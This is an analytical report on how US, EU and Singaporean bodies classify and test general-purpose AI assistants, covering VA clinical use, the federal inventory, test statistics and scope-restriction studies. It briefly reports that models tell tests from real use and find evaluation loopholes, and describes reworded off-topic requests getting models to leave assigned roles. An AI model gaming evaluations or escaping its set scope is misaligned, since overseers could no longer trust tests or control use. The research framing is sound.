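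The leaders also put getting the tools to staff quickly ahead of safeguards they thought impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of M-25-21, in which OMB orders agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. There is also a practical case for this approach, because applying a full set of practices to every possible use of a chat assistant would take a great deal of work, most of it on tasks such as rewording emails.

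The inspectors replied that the same memorandum calls for risk management in proportion to the risks an agency can anticipate. Because OMB's duties apply to uses, VA could also have classed the drafting of clinical notes as high-impact on any tool, without doing the same for emails.

The inspectors' own use of AI shows how easily a careful user can conclude that the safeguards do not apply. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other documents, and stated that this was not high-impact because AI was not "the principal basis" for their decisions. They used standardised prompts that others had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the originals. A clinician who corrects a draft note before signing it could also claim that AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, but VA had no process for standardising, reviewing or evaluating the prompts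 that clinicians were sharing.

#### What Veterans Affairs agreed to do

The under secretary for health agreed in principle that VA should define which clinical uses of general-purpose assistants it permits and who oversees them. He fully accepted a second recommendation, to evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the Scribe should be adapted for the assistants. He also accepted a third, on monitoring AI-related risks in patient safety programmes.

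A workgroup is to write the guidance by April 2027, when clinicians will have had the tools for at least 18 months since the review began. The guidance will cover performance checks before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training for each use, technical controls and penalties for inappropriate use. VA will also keep an updated list of the general-purpose tools it covers. Neither the second recommendation nor the department's reply commits VA to classifying the assistants as high-impact, but clinical uses will get much the same safeguards if VA carries out the plan.

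### What the federal inventory leaves out

Agencies classify their own uses, so the annual inventory is the main public record of those classifications. In the 2025 inventory, agencies labelled 445 of 3,611 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. VA reported 215 of those, nearly half. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reworking of OMB's data, gives figures for the other agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the longest list, with 447 uses, but labelled only two as high-impact. NASA labelled one of its 425. It told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, and that it had considered three uses as possibly high-impact but found after a thorough assessment that they did not meet the criteria. A low share does not prove that an agency is avoiding the label, because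 agencies' missions and stages of development differ so much. But VA and HHS both do a great deal of medical work, and VA labelled 59% of its uses as high-impact while HHS labelled 0.4%.

Another 110 uses fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but agencies judged that they were not. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies said this was because AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

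Her institution's own analysis, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), compared the labels under the two administrations. In 2024, agencies had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the categories for AI that affects rights or safety. That percentage implies a 2024 total of about 2,130, well above the 1,757 that some reports of the inventory use, so estimates of its growth vary. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that had a risk label in 2024:

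- 175, or 85%, were high-impact in 2025.
- 32 lost their label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Eight other uses gained a label for the first time. Agencies kept most existing labels under the new definition, and when they removed one, they usually cited "principal basis." The comparison provides little evidence about general-purpose assistants, because many of them were new or had never been labeled.

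Many everyday uses of assistants do not get their own entry. OMB considers it impracticable to report every instance of AI in commercial software, so an agency can declare any of 20 common uses once for all its offices. These include summarising long reports, writing first drafts, sorting incoming email and searching for agency information. High-impact uses still need their own entries.

That exception depends on somebody noticing that a particular use belongs in the full inventory because it is high-impact, and the shared entry makes this less likely. "Generating first drafts of documents" accurately describes both a press officer's and a clinician's work with an assistant. Once an agency has declared drafting as a common use, it has no form for recording what people are drafting.

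A few agencies provide more detail. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a separate spreadsheet estimating the number of licences for each common use. These estimates give some sense of scale, but they don't show whether a licence holder is drafting newsletters or decisions.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, FedScoop reported. Some assistants do appear in the full inventory, where Government Executive counted 102 uses that run on a version of Copilot.

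Earlier figures show how quickly agencies began adopting language models and similar tools. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, covered 11 agencies. Their reported uses of generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images or other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their reported uses of all AI roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. About 61% of the generative uses supported internal work such as writing and finding information, 15% were in government services and 9% were in health. More than half were still being planned, acquired or developed. The figures count the projects agencies described, so an agency that gives a chatbot to 10,000 people may add only one use to the total.

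### Labels that disappeared around the deadline

An agency that missed the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the minimum practices in place could keep using the AI if it decided the use was not high-impact after all. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their updated inventories with the earlier ones.

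The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two tools in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants. The change exempted them from the required practices. The original label may have been overcautious, since much of what people do with Copilot is routine, or the laboratory may have been unable to test so general a product in time. Outsiders can't tell which, because the department gave no reason and did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Someone at Energy had at first put a general-purpose assistant in the high-impact category, which VA's leaders thought did not fit.

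The Environmental Protection Agency took the label off an AI-powered records management system. A spokesperson said the agency was checking the status of its AI uses across its offices as part of a standard process, but did not explain this change.

Other agencies kept a use's high-impact label but changed its status. VA moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either back to an earlier stage or into retirement, and filled in the compliance details for the 90 that remained deployed. The Department of State retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of federal standards. In these cases the deadline appears to have worked roughly as OMB intended, although VA did not publicly give a reason for each of its four changes.

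A high-impact label does not guarantee that an agency follows the practices, either. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information about risk management. Agencies compiled most of those entries before the April deadline, and a blank field may mean that an agency had not done the work or only that it had not reported it.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

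Under the EU AI Act, the provider, normally the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, is the first to classify it. The system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, including evaluating, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. A company must meet the high-risk requirements before selling a tool for that purpose. The authority that uses the tool is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

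A system in one of the listed areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. Like the "principal basis" test, this exception allows for AI that plays a minor part in a decision. It does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on the classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026.

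General-purpose assistants are hard to classify under this scheme. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, directly or as part of other systems. A supplier that markets an assistant for drafting and summarising has not specified a purpose listed in Annex III, even though the assistant will answer a question about someone's eligibility for housing support.

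Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A local council in the EU that told its staff to assess housing applications with a chat assistant would therefore need a risk management process, technical documentation, a design that allows human oversight, and a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

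Article 25 is more direct than anything in M-25-21. OMB also treats a change of purpose as a significant modification, but mainly expects the agency to reassess its own system. Article 25 places specific legal duties on whoever made the change, which leaves less room to argue that the supplier or the individual user was responsible.

It has two weak points when the change consists of a prompt. The first is that it can be hard to tell when the purpose has changed. A council that writes a policy or a system prompt for assessing applications has clearly given the assistant a new purpose. It is less clear that a single official does so by typing a question, because the Act defines intended purpose by what a provider specifies in documents. The council also might not find out that the official had asked it.

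The other weakness is that the council would have to document a system built on a model it did not develop. The original supplier must cooperate and give the council, as the new provider, what it needs, unless the supplier has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier could put that statement in its terms and withhold its documentation, leaving the council with duties it could hardly meet. The ban might deter a careful council from high-risk uses, but it would do little to stop an official who has never read the terms.

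None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

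The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 25 is in section 3, so until December 2027 a public authority in the EU can use a general-purpose assistant to assess people's eligibility for benefits without taking on a provider's duties under the Act. Data protection and equality law still apply.

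## Does testing before deployment say anything about untested uses?

Once an agency classes a use as high-impact, the first of the seven US practices requires the agency to test the system. The results cover the kinds of case that the testers tried. Staff will also give a general-purpose assistant work that nobody tested, so the agency needs to know how well the results apply to that work.

### What a clean test supports

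Suppose the council from the earlier example checks 300 of the assistant's summaries and finds no serious error. Even an assistant that makes a serious error in one of every 500 summaries would pass this test more than half the time.

The council can still calculate a plausible upper limit on the failure rate. If each summary fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n summaries in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%. Any higher failure rate would make n successes even less likely, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

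The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble later use. 300 summaries from three families' files would count for much less than 300 from different households. To make the tests resemble later use, the council would ideally pick them at random from the same stream of work. A random sample of case notes meets that condition for summarising, but it contains no questions about fraud, so it puts no bound on how often the assistant gets those wrong.

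Let q be the share of later use that goes to a new task, e_tested the failure rate on the task the council tested, and e_new the failure rate on the new task. The overall failure rate is:

(1 − q) · e_tested + q · e_new

If a fifth of later requests are about fraud and the assistant gets 15% of them wrong, the overall error rate can reach 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%, almost four times the bound from the tests. Even if every summary were perfect, the overall rate would be 3%. The council could not have predicted this because its tests measured only e_tested.

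The overall rate also doesn't show which people the errors affect. The 15% error rate applies to claimants who are the subject of a fraud question, and a false accusation can do far more harm than a missing detail in a summary.

A small second test would probably have exposed the problem. If the council had tried 20 fraud cases with known answers, an assistant that fails 15% of the time would have had a 96% chance of failing at least once. Passing all 20 would not have shown that the assistant was reliable, because failure rates of up to 14% would still have been plausible. The council would also have run the test only if somebody had noticed the new task.

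### Rewording the same task

The bound can also fail when the task stays the same and only the prompt changes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how much prompts matter for clinical notes. The inspectors at Veterans Affairs (VA) cited this study in their review of chat tools.

The researchers had a 2023 version of GPT-4 turn transcripts of primary care consultations into notes. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. Fifty doctors marked the results, with two checking each sentence and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The researchers counted a sentence in a note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. Either kind of error was "major" if,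 left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

Across all 450 notes, 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) were hallucinations, and 44% of those were major. Omissions were more common, at 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), but only 16.7% were major. The hallucinations included 82 fabrications and 56 negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation and mostly appeared in the plan for the patient's care.

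Those percentages are averages over all the experiments, and individual set-ups did much better or worse. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for five of these set-ups.

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with a new template and style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
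| Model extracts facts first, then writes the note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Output in a fixed data format, first version (experiment 6) | 4 or fewer | 61 | 130 |
| Output in a fixed data format, last version (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

In experiment 8, the researchers prompted the model to include important negatives, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. In experiment 3, they had used a prompt saying that every decision was a matter of life or death. They changed several things between the two experiments, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

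Experiment 5 had the most surprising result. Its notes had 25 major hallucinations, an average of one each, compared with 4 in experiment 3, even though the model was asked to extract the facts before writing. The experiment changed the workflow as well as the wording, so it is not a pure test of rephrasing. Still, the effect would have been hard to predict from the instructions, and the team had to count the errors again to find it.

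The samples are small enough that a fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance, though a rise from four to 25 is unlikely to be. The researchers also refined their prompts by comparing them on the same transcripts, so the best ones would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations. Asgari and colleagues work for the company Tortus AI and took their first prompts from its product. They report that their best set-ups made fewer errors than an earlier study found in human-written notes, which averaged about one error and four omissions each.

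VA staff had shared 79 clinical prompts, and the department had not centrally evaluated any of them. If VA had tested one, it would have learned that prompt's error rate but little about the other 78.

Error rates vary even more between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Studies use different models, documents and definitions of an error, so differences in prompts explain only part of that range. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested a model on data from institutions or populations not involved in its development. A hospital that relied on one of the other 28 would be assuming that its patients and records are similar enough to those in the study.

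Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, because developers put a lot of effort into training models to follow instructions. Asgari and colleagues tested only one model, from 2023, so their results can't settle this. An agency could check its own assistant by giving it the same cases in several wordings. Even a model that rewording didn't affect at all would only make e_tested more dependable, because the official's fraud question was a different task, not a reworded request for a summary.

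### Predicting one task from another

An agency could do less testing if it could estimate e_new from results it already had. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, are working towards this. They compare AI systems to high jumpers. A coach who knows that a jumper can clear two metres can predict the result at any height. Knowing that the jumper has cleared 85% of attempts is much less useful for predicting the next jump, unless the coach also knows how high the bars were.

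The method has three steps:

1. The researchers define 18 basic abilities, such as working memory and understanding what other people think. A language model rates how much of each ability a test question requires, on a scale from 0 to 5, using written criteria. The researchers then estimate an AI system's level in each ability from the questions it gets right and wrong.
2. People who do a job rate how important each ability is for their work.
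3. The researchers combine the two into a score for how well the system suits the job.

One study profiled six AI systems and surveyed 410 employees in six occupational fields. The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families. Different work activities required largely the same core abilities.

The second finding offers some support for applying test results to untested uses. If most office work draws on the same abilities, a model that is strong in them should be a reasonable candidate for many jobs, including untested ones. But the finding also means that the ratings do little to distinguish between tasks. Summarising case notes and judging fraud might get similar scores even if the assistant is much worse at one of them.

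The scores can't be used to estimate e_new in any case. The researchers measured the systems' abilities, but employees rated only how important each ability was compared with the others, not how much of it the work required. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the method as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a replacement for piloting. They validated the profiling on simulated systems, which shows that it can recover a known set of abilities, but not that it can predict how often a real system will fail in a real office.

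They also point out that agencies should want a test to show whether a system's failures are predictable. A weaker system that fails in predictable places can be safer to deploy than a stronger one that fails at random, because staff know which outputs to check. If failures are unpredictable, staff must either check everything, which uses up much of the time the system saves, or accept a risk they can't describe. People's instincts are a poor guide to where a system will fail. A person who can write a good legal summary can usually also count the parties to the case, but an AI system that writes one just as well may miscount them.

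### Do benchmarks measure the work?

When an agency has no test results of its own, it may rely on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed marking method. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. A high score shows that a model can choose the right answer from a list, but agencies mostly want models to write letters, notes and summaries.

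Medicine has the same mismatch. Asgari and colleagues observe that researchers have usually tested models' clinical abilities with licensing exam questions, which measure knowledge and reasoning. In their own study, they counted a different kind of error, such as writing that a patient has a symptom the patient denied having. A model that knows a lot of medicine can still make such errors.

Automatic scoring can also miss such errors. Asgari and colleagues criticise several common measures for focusing on surface similarity between texts. One of these is BERTScore, the UK Government's example of a measure for language models. A similarity measure may give "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" close scores because they differ by one short word, although a doctor would treat them as opposites.

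*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark scores repeatedly failed to be reliably useful. The paper attributes this to several recurring mistakes by evaluators. They use something easy to measure as a stand-in for something complex without checking that the two are correlated. They also mistake short-term performance, or what people achieve with AI's help, for a lasting ability. The cases show that a good score can mislead, but not how often, because documented cases are not a random sample of deployments.

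The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reaches a similar conclusion from a much wider body of research. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Leading models match experts on many standard exams but still fail at some basic tasks. They also do worse in languages less common in their training data, so a council that tested a model only on English case notes would have little evidence of how well it handles notes in Somali.

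The experts also found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and find loopholes in evaluations. Their main worry is that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before a model's release. This less clearly affects a test of housing summaries, where a model has no obvious reason to behave differently. But the 3/n bound holds only if the system treats test cases and real cases alike, and the experts' finding weakens that assumption.

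Benchmarks can still help an agency choose between models, but it would be a mistake to treat a published score as an estimate of the agency's own failure rate.

### Testing without access to the model

Most agencies buy their assistants and can't inspect the underlying model. OMB allows them to query the service or send test data to the supplier, but it doesn't specify how many test cases to use or what result counts as a pass.

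Querying the service is usually the better choice. The agency tests the product as its staff will use it, including any hidden system prompt and filters, and it chooses the test cases and marks the answers. It can see that an answer is wrong but often can't tell why. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should run at least some cases several times.

A supplier can run far more cases, but the agency has to trust that the supplier used the same version and settings as the product on sale. The supplier also sees the test cases and could use them to improve the model's score, so the agency would need new ones next time. The agency can send only data it is free to share, which may rule out the real case files that would make the most realistic test.

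Neither option seriously limits what an agency can learn about untested uses. Even with full access to a model, an agency would have to try some cases to find out how often the model fails at a new task, because researchers understand too little about how these models work inside. It can try those cases without full access.

### Singapore's Starter Kit

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closest to a complete test method for language models. It is voluntary and applies to both companies and public bodies. It is based partly on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), much existing work tested the safety of models but neglected the reliability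 of finished applications.

IMDA sets out three steps. In the first, the team lists the common ways people will use the application and decides which of five risks matter for each: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and manipulation by hostile prompts. For a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories, the main risk is inaccuracy. If it also gives advice on how urgently patients need care, the team must check whether it recommends less care for some groups. The team sets a passing mark for each risk before testing, so that nobody can quietly change it after seeing the results.

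In the second step, the team tests the whole application from the outside, which an agency can do without access to the model. It then tests the parts, such as the filters or the component that looks up documents, to find where errors come from. IMDA recommends varying the wording of test questions, including spelling mistakes in them, and running the tests repeatedly. It also recommends red teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss.

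The third step is to analyse the failures as well as count them. An application that is right 99% of the time could still be unacceptable if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below about 6% if 50 prompts produce no failures, and below 1.5% if 200 produce none. That may be enough for a tool that suggests wording for newsletters, but a hospital would want many more test cases.

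Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA estimates. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

#### Applying the method to a general-purpose assistant

The method works best for an application with a clear purpose. IMDA says test questions should be "task specific" and match that purpose. It describes the domain of a general-purpose chatbot as "unbounded", so testers have no complete list of topics to sample from.

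An agency could still list the most common tasks and test each one. Suppose it tests ten tasks with 50 prompts each and finds no failures. These results put the failure rate for each task below about 6%, but they give no bound for an eleventh task. The agency could combine all 500 results to put the overall failure rate below 0.6% only if staff used the assistant for those ten tasks in equal shares and for nothing else.

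For applications with a limited job, IMDA recommends a further test with questions from outside that job. For example, a shop's customer service chatbot should decline to say whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. This is one of the few tests in the guidance that directly covers unintended uses. It measures whether the application refuses them, not how well it would perform them. The test makes no sense for an assistant that is supposed to accept any task.

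IMDA gives the example of Litmus, a service that lets Singapore's government agencies test their applications with 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers. The default passing mark is 95% safe answers, so an application could pass with 80 unsafe ones. Ordinary users would see unsafe answers much less often, because few of them try to provoke the system. A single failure of the most serious kinds, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

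IMDA describes pre-deployment tests as a snapshot and lists occasions for testing again, including scheduled reviews, user feedback, new features, and changes to the model or system prompt. The list doesn't include new kinds of user requests, although feedback might reveal them. The official's fraud question would lead to a new test only if somebody told the testers about it.

### What an agency could test once

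Some properties may depend more on the model or product than on the task, and agencies could save a lot of work by testing those once. OMB tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance where they can. The most promising candidates for one-time testing are data leakage, bias and general factual reliability, and the evidence differs for each.

Data leakage is the best candidate for a risk where test results apply to untested uses. A model can reveal sensitive details from its training data, and OMB asks agencies to assess that risk. The training data are the same for every use, so one thorough test of a model version should be informative about many uses. An assistant can also leak information from files and records that the agency connects to it. IMDA offers no ready-made benchmark for this, because the risk depends on what the application can access and who will see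 its answers. An agency could probably test once for each set of connections and users, rather than for each task.

Test results on bias transfer less well to untested uses. In late 2024, IMDA and its partners had experts from nine Asian countries look for cultural stereotypes in language models' answers. They found that such bias was not uncommon in everyday use, and that gender bias was the most frequent kind, often in situations involving women and caregiving. These findings give any agency that uses the models a reason for caution, but they do not show whether the council's assistant would name more claimants from one ethnic group in a list of fraud suspects.

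To find that out, the council would have to test the fraud task itself. It could give the assistant pairs of cases that are identical except for the claimant's name or another detail that indicates ethnicity, and see whether the answers change. IMDA recommends such tests but lists no standard benchmark for biased decisions because, it says, each use has its own definition of fairness and its own legitimate reasons for treating people differently. Age may legitimately affect a decision about a pension, for example, but not one about a library card.

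General factual reliability is the hardest to define because it covers at least two abilities, recalling facts and accurately reporting what a document says. A model may do the first well and the second badly. Tests of general knowledge measure recall, but writing clinical notes and case summaries depends mostly on accurate reporting. Recall can also vary by subject. IMDA notes that a chatbot may answer financial questions well and medical ones poorly.

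In one security trial, standard tests were useful but not enough. CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore, checks suspicious messages that people send it on WhatsApp. Advai, a British testing firm, first tried several hundred standard attack prompts on it, which gave a quick picture of how the service reacted. Advai then used 386 prompts that people had written for the trial, including imitation scams. IMDA reports that these tailored prompts were essential for finding potential weaknesses peculiar to the service.

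In all these areas, a bad test result is likely to be a better guide to untested uses than a good one. If a model invents facts in answer to simple questions, an agency has reason to distrust it for most work that depends on facts, but a model that answers them well may still fail at harder or less familiar work. Shared tests are therefore better suited to ruling products out than to approving them for any use.

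Even a result that carries over between tasks applies only to the version the agency tested. IMDA warns that further training, which suppliers use to adapt a model to a product, can weaken the model's safeguards. It suggests checking that the finished application is at least as safe as the model it runs on. The supplier may also replace the model later, and the agency would have to repeat even the tests it hoped to run only once.

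## Can instructions and filters hold a model to one approved use?

The council's tests no longer covered all of its assistant's work once an official asked it about fraud. If the council could make the assistant refuse everything except summaries, the tests, impact assessment and staff training would again cover everything it does. This approach, called scope restriction, uses instructions or filters to make a general model refuse everything outside one task.

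A restriction can fail by letting an off-topic request through or by refusing a legitimate one. The rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because an assistant that refused every request would never make the first error but would be useless.

### Four ways to confine a model

The easiest method is a system prompt that states the task and tells the model to decline anything else. It takes minutes to write and can cover requests that nobody thought to list. But the model has to classify each request as within the task or outside it, and it may misclassify some or follow the user's instructions over the system prompt.

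An agency can add a separate classifier, usually a much smaller model, to reject requests that look off-topic before they reach the main model. The agency can test and adjust the classifier separately from the main model. The classifier's only input is the text of the request, so it can't take account of what the official will do with the answer.

With retrieval, the software searches an approved set of documents, passes the relevant passages to the model and instructs it to answer only from them. This limits the information the model is given, but not what it can do with that information, so it can still write a poem about council tax. If the approved documents are case notes, they are also the material the official needs for the fraud question.

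The last option is an interface with no free-text box. An official picks a file and presses a "Summarise" button, and the software sends a fixed prompt. This is the strongest barrier to staff giving the model other tasks, because they have nowhere to type them. But it can't control how the official uses the summary, and it removes most of the reason for buying a general-purpose assistant. Staff who find it too limited may turn to public chatbots, which many council staff were already using informally in 2023.

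### How often models step outside an assigned role

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in models confined only by a system prompt. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the role, listed what to answer and what to refuse, and gave examples.

The researchers then gave each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 outside it, taken from the MMLU exam benchmark. They also reworded every outside question to look like part of the job without changing the answer. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English only. The table gives the English error rates for eight of the models.

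| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Reworded off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
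| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all three error rates at about 5% or less. GPT-5 handled plain questions nearly as well but answered more than a third of the reworded ones. Mistral and GPT-4o mini answered fewer reworded questions than GPT-5 but refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions.

In the earlier example, a fifth of the requests to the council's assistant were about fraud. If the assistant answered these as often as GPT-5 answered plain off-topic questions, they would make up only about 0.4% of the requests it answered, and the old test results would describe nearly all of its work. If it answered them as often as GPT-5 answered the reworded questions, the share would be about 8.5%. The fraud requests are more like the reworded questions because they concern the same claimants and files as the approved task.

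This is only an illustration, because the study's off-topic questions were exam questions. A bank assistant that answers a physics question has clearly left its role, but office tasks overlap. Lei and colleagues treat any off-topic answer, however harmless, as a sign that the operator has lost control of the assistant. That makes sense as a warning, but their percentages don't predict how often a council's assistant would accept an office task it wasn't approved for.

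Some models did better when the researchers added a reminder after each question to return to the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then answered only 15% of the reworded questions, down from 96%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. After adding even one sentence, an agency would have to measure again how often the model answers questions it should refuse and refuses questions it should answer.

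#### Newer models

The study includes no models from 2026, and comparable figures for them are hard to find. The results suggest that the best models had largely solved the easier part of the problem, refusing plain off-topic questions, by 2025. All three leading closed models refused at least 95% of such questions.

A model's size may explain as much of this as its age. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite belong to the same generation, but Flash-Lite answered 63% of the reworded questions and Pro answered fewer than 1%. An agency that picks a small model to save money could therefore find it much less confined to the approved use than the supplier's best results suggest.

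When the models reasoned step by step before answering, as is now common, one Qwen-3 model's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 97% to 38%, while that of another Qwen-3 model of almost the same size rose from 82% to nearly 100%.

### The off-topic filter from Singapore's GovTech

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, chose to filter requests with a classifier. An agency needs such a filter before launch, when it has no real requests to train it on. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) therefore had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system and user prompts, half on-topic and half off-topic, and used examples from this collection to train two small models.

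The filter reads an application's system prompt alongside the user's request and estimates the probability that the request is off-topic. One filter can therefore serve many applications. The agency chooses the probability threshold for refusing a request. A lower threshold blocks more off-topic requests but also more legitimate ones.

The researchers tested the filters on about 17,000 of the artificial pairs and reported precision, the share of rejected requests that really were off-topic. Because the pairs were split evenly between off-topic and legitimate requests, readers can also use precision to estimate the share of legitimate requests refused.

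| Method | Off-topic requests let through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Small filter, reading both prompts together | 1% | 1% |
| Small filter, reading each prompt separately | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions only | 9% | 16% |

The best filter made fewer errors of both kinds than instructions alone. *Fence* (2026) also reports that small models trained to filter requests for a particular use did better than simple prompts.

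Real requests would not split evenly between on-topic and off-topic. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests and 2% are off-topic. A filter with both error rates at 1% would stop 198 of the 200 off-topic requests, but it would also refuse 98 of the 9,800 legitimate ones, so about a third of its refusals would be wrong. With GPT-4o and instructions alone, about 600 legitimate requests would fail. Staff who are repeatedly refused by mistake will push for a looser threshold, which will let more off-topic requests through.

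The filters were also less reliable on requests that GPT-4o had not written. Chua and colleagues paired three outside collections of harmful requests with unrelated system prompts, so the filters should have flagged every request as off-topic. The filter that scored best on artificial data caught 74% to 83% of them, and the other caught 86% to 99%. Almost all of this work was in English, and the researchers warn that real use may differ significantly from their artificial data.

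They add that "off-topic" means little if the system prompt is as open as "chat about anything". Such a filter can help an agency turn a general model into a purpose-built tool, but it can do almost nothing for an assistant that the agency wants to keep general-purpose.

### Telling a model not to give medical directives

Some restrictions limit the kind of answer a model may give on a permitted subject. Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it gives a clinician a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment. Software that offers only general information for a professional to weigh can be exempt. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model from giving such directives.

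The researchers told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were supporting a doctor's office without FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in time-critical emergencies. They first asked the models for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each model through five scenarios, five times each.

Both models kept to the rule in their final answers about preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke it in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 52%. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates in emergencies.

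The models tested are old, and the researchers seem to have typed the rules into an ordinary chat, where rules carry less weight than in a system prompt. Current models might do better with the rules in a system prompt. The researchers also judged all the advice clinically appropriate. A model that names the right drug to treat an overdose has broken its instructions, but a refusal could have been worse for the patient.

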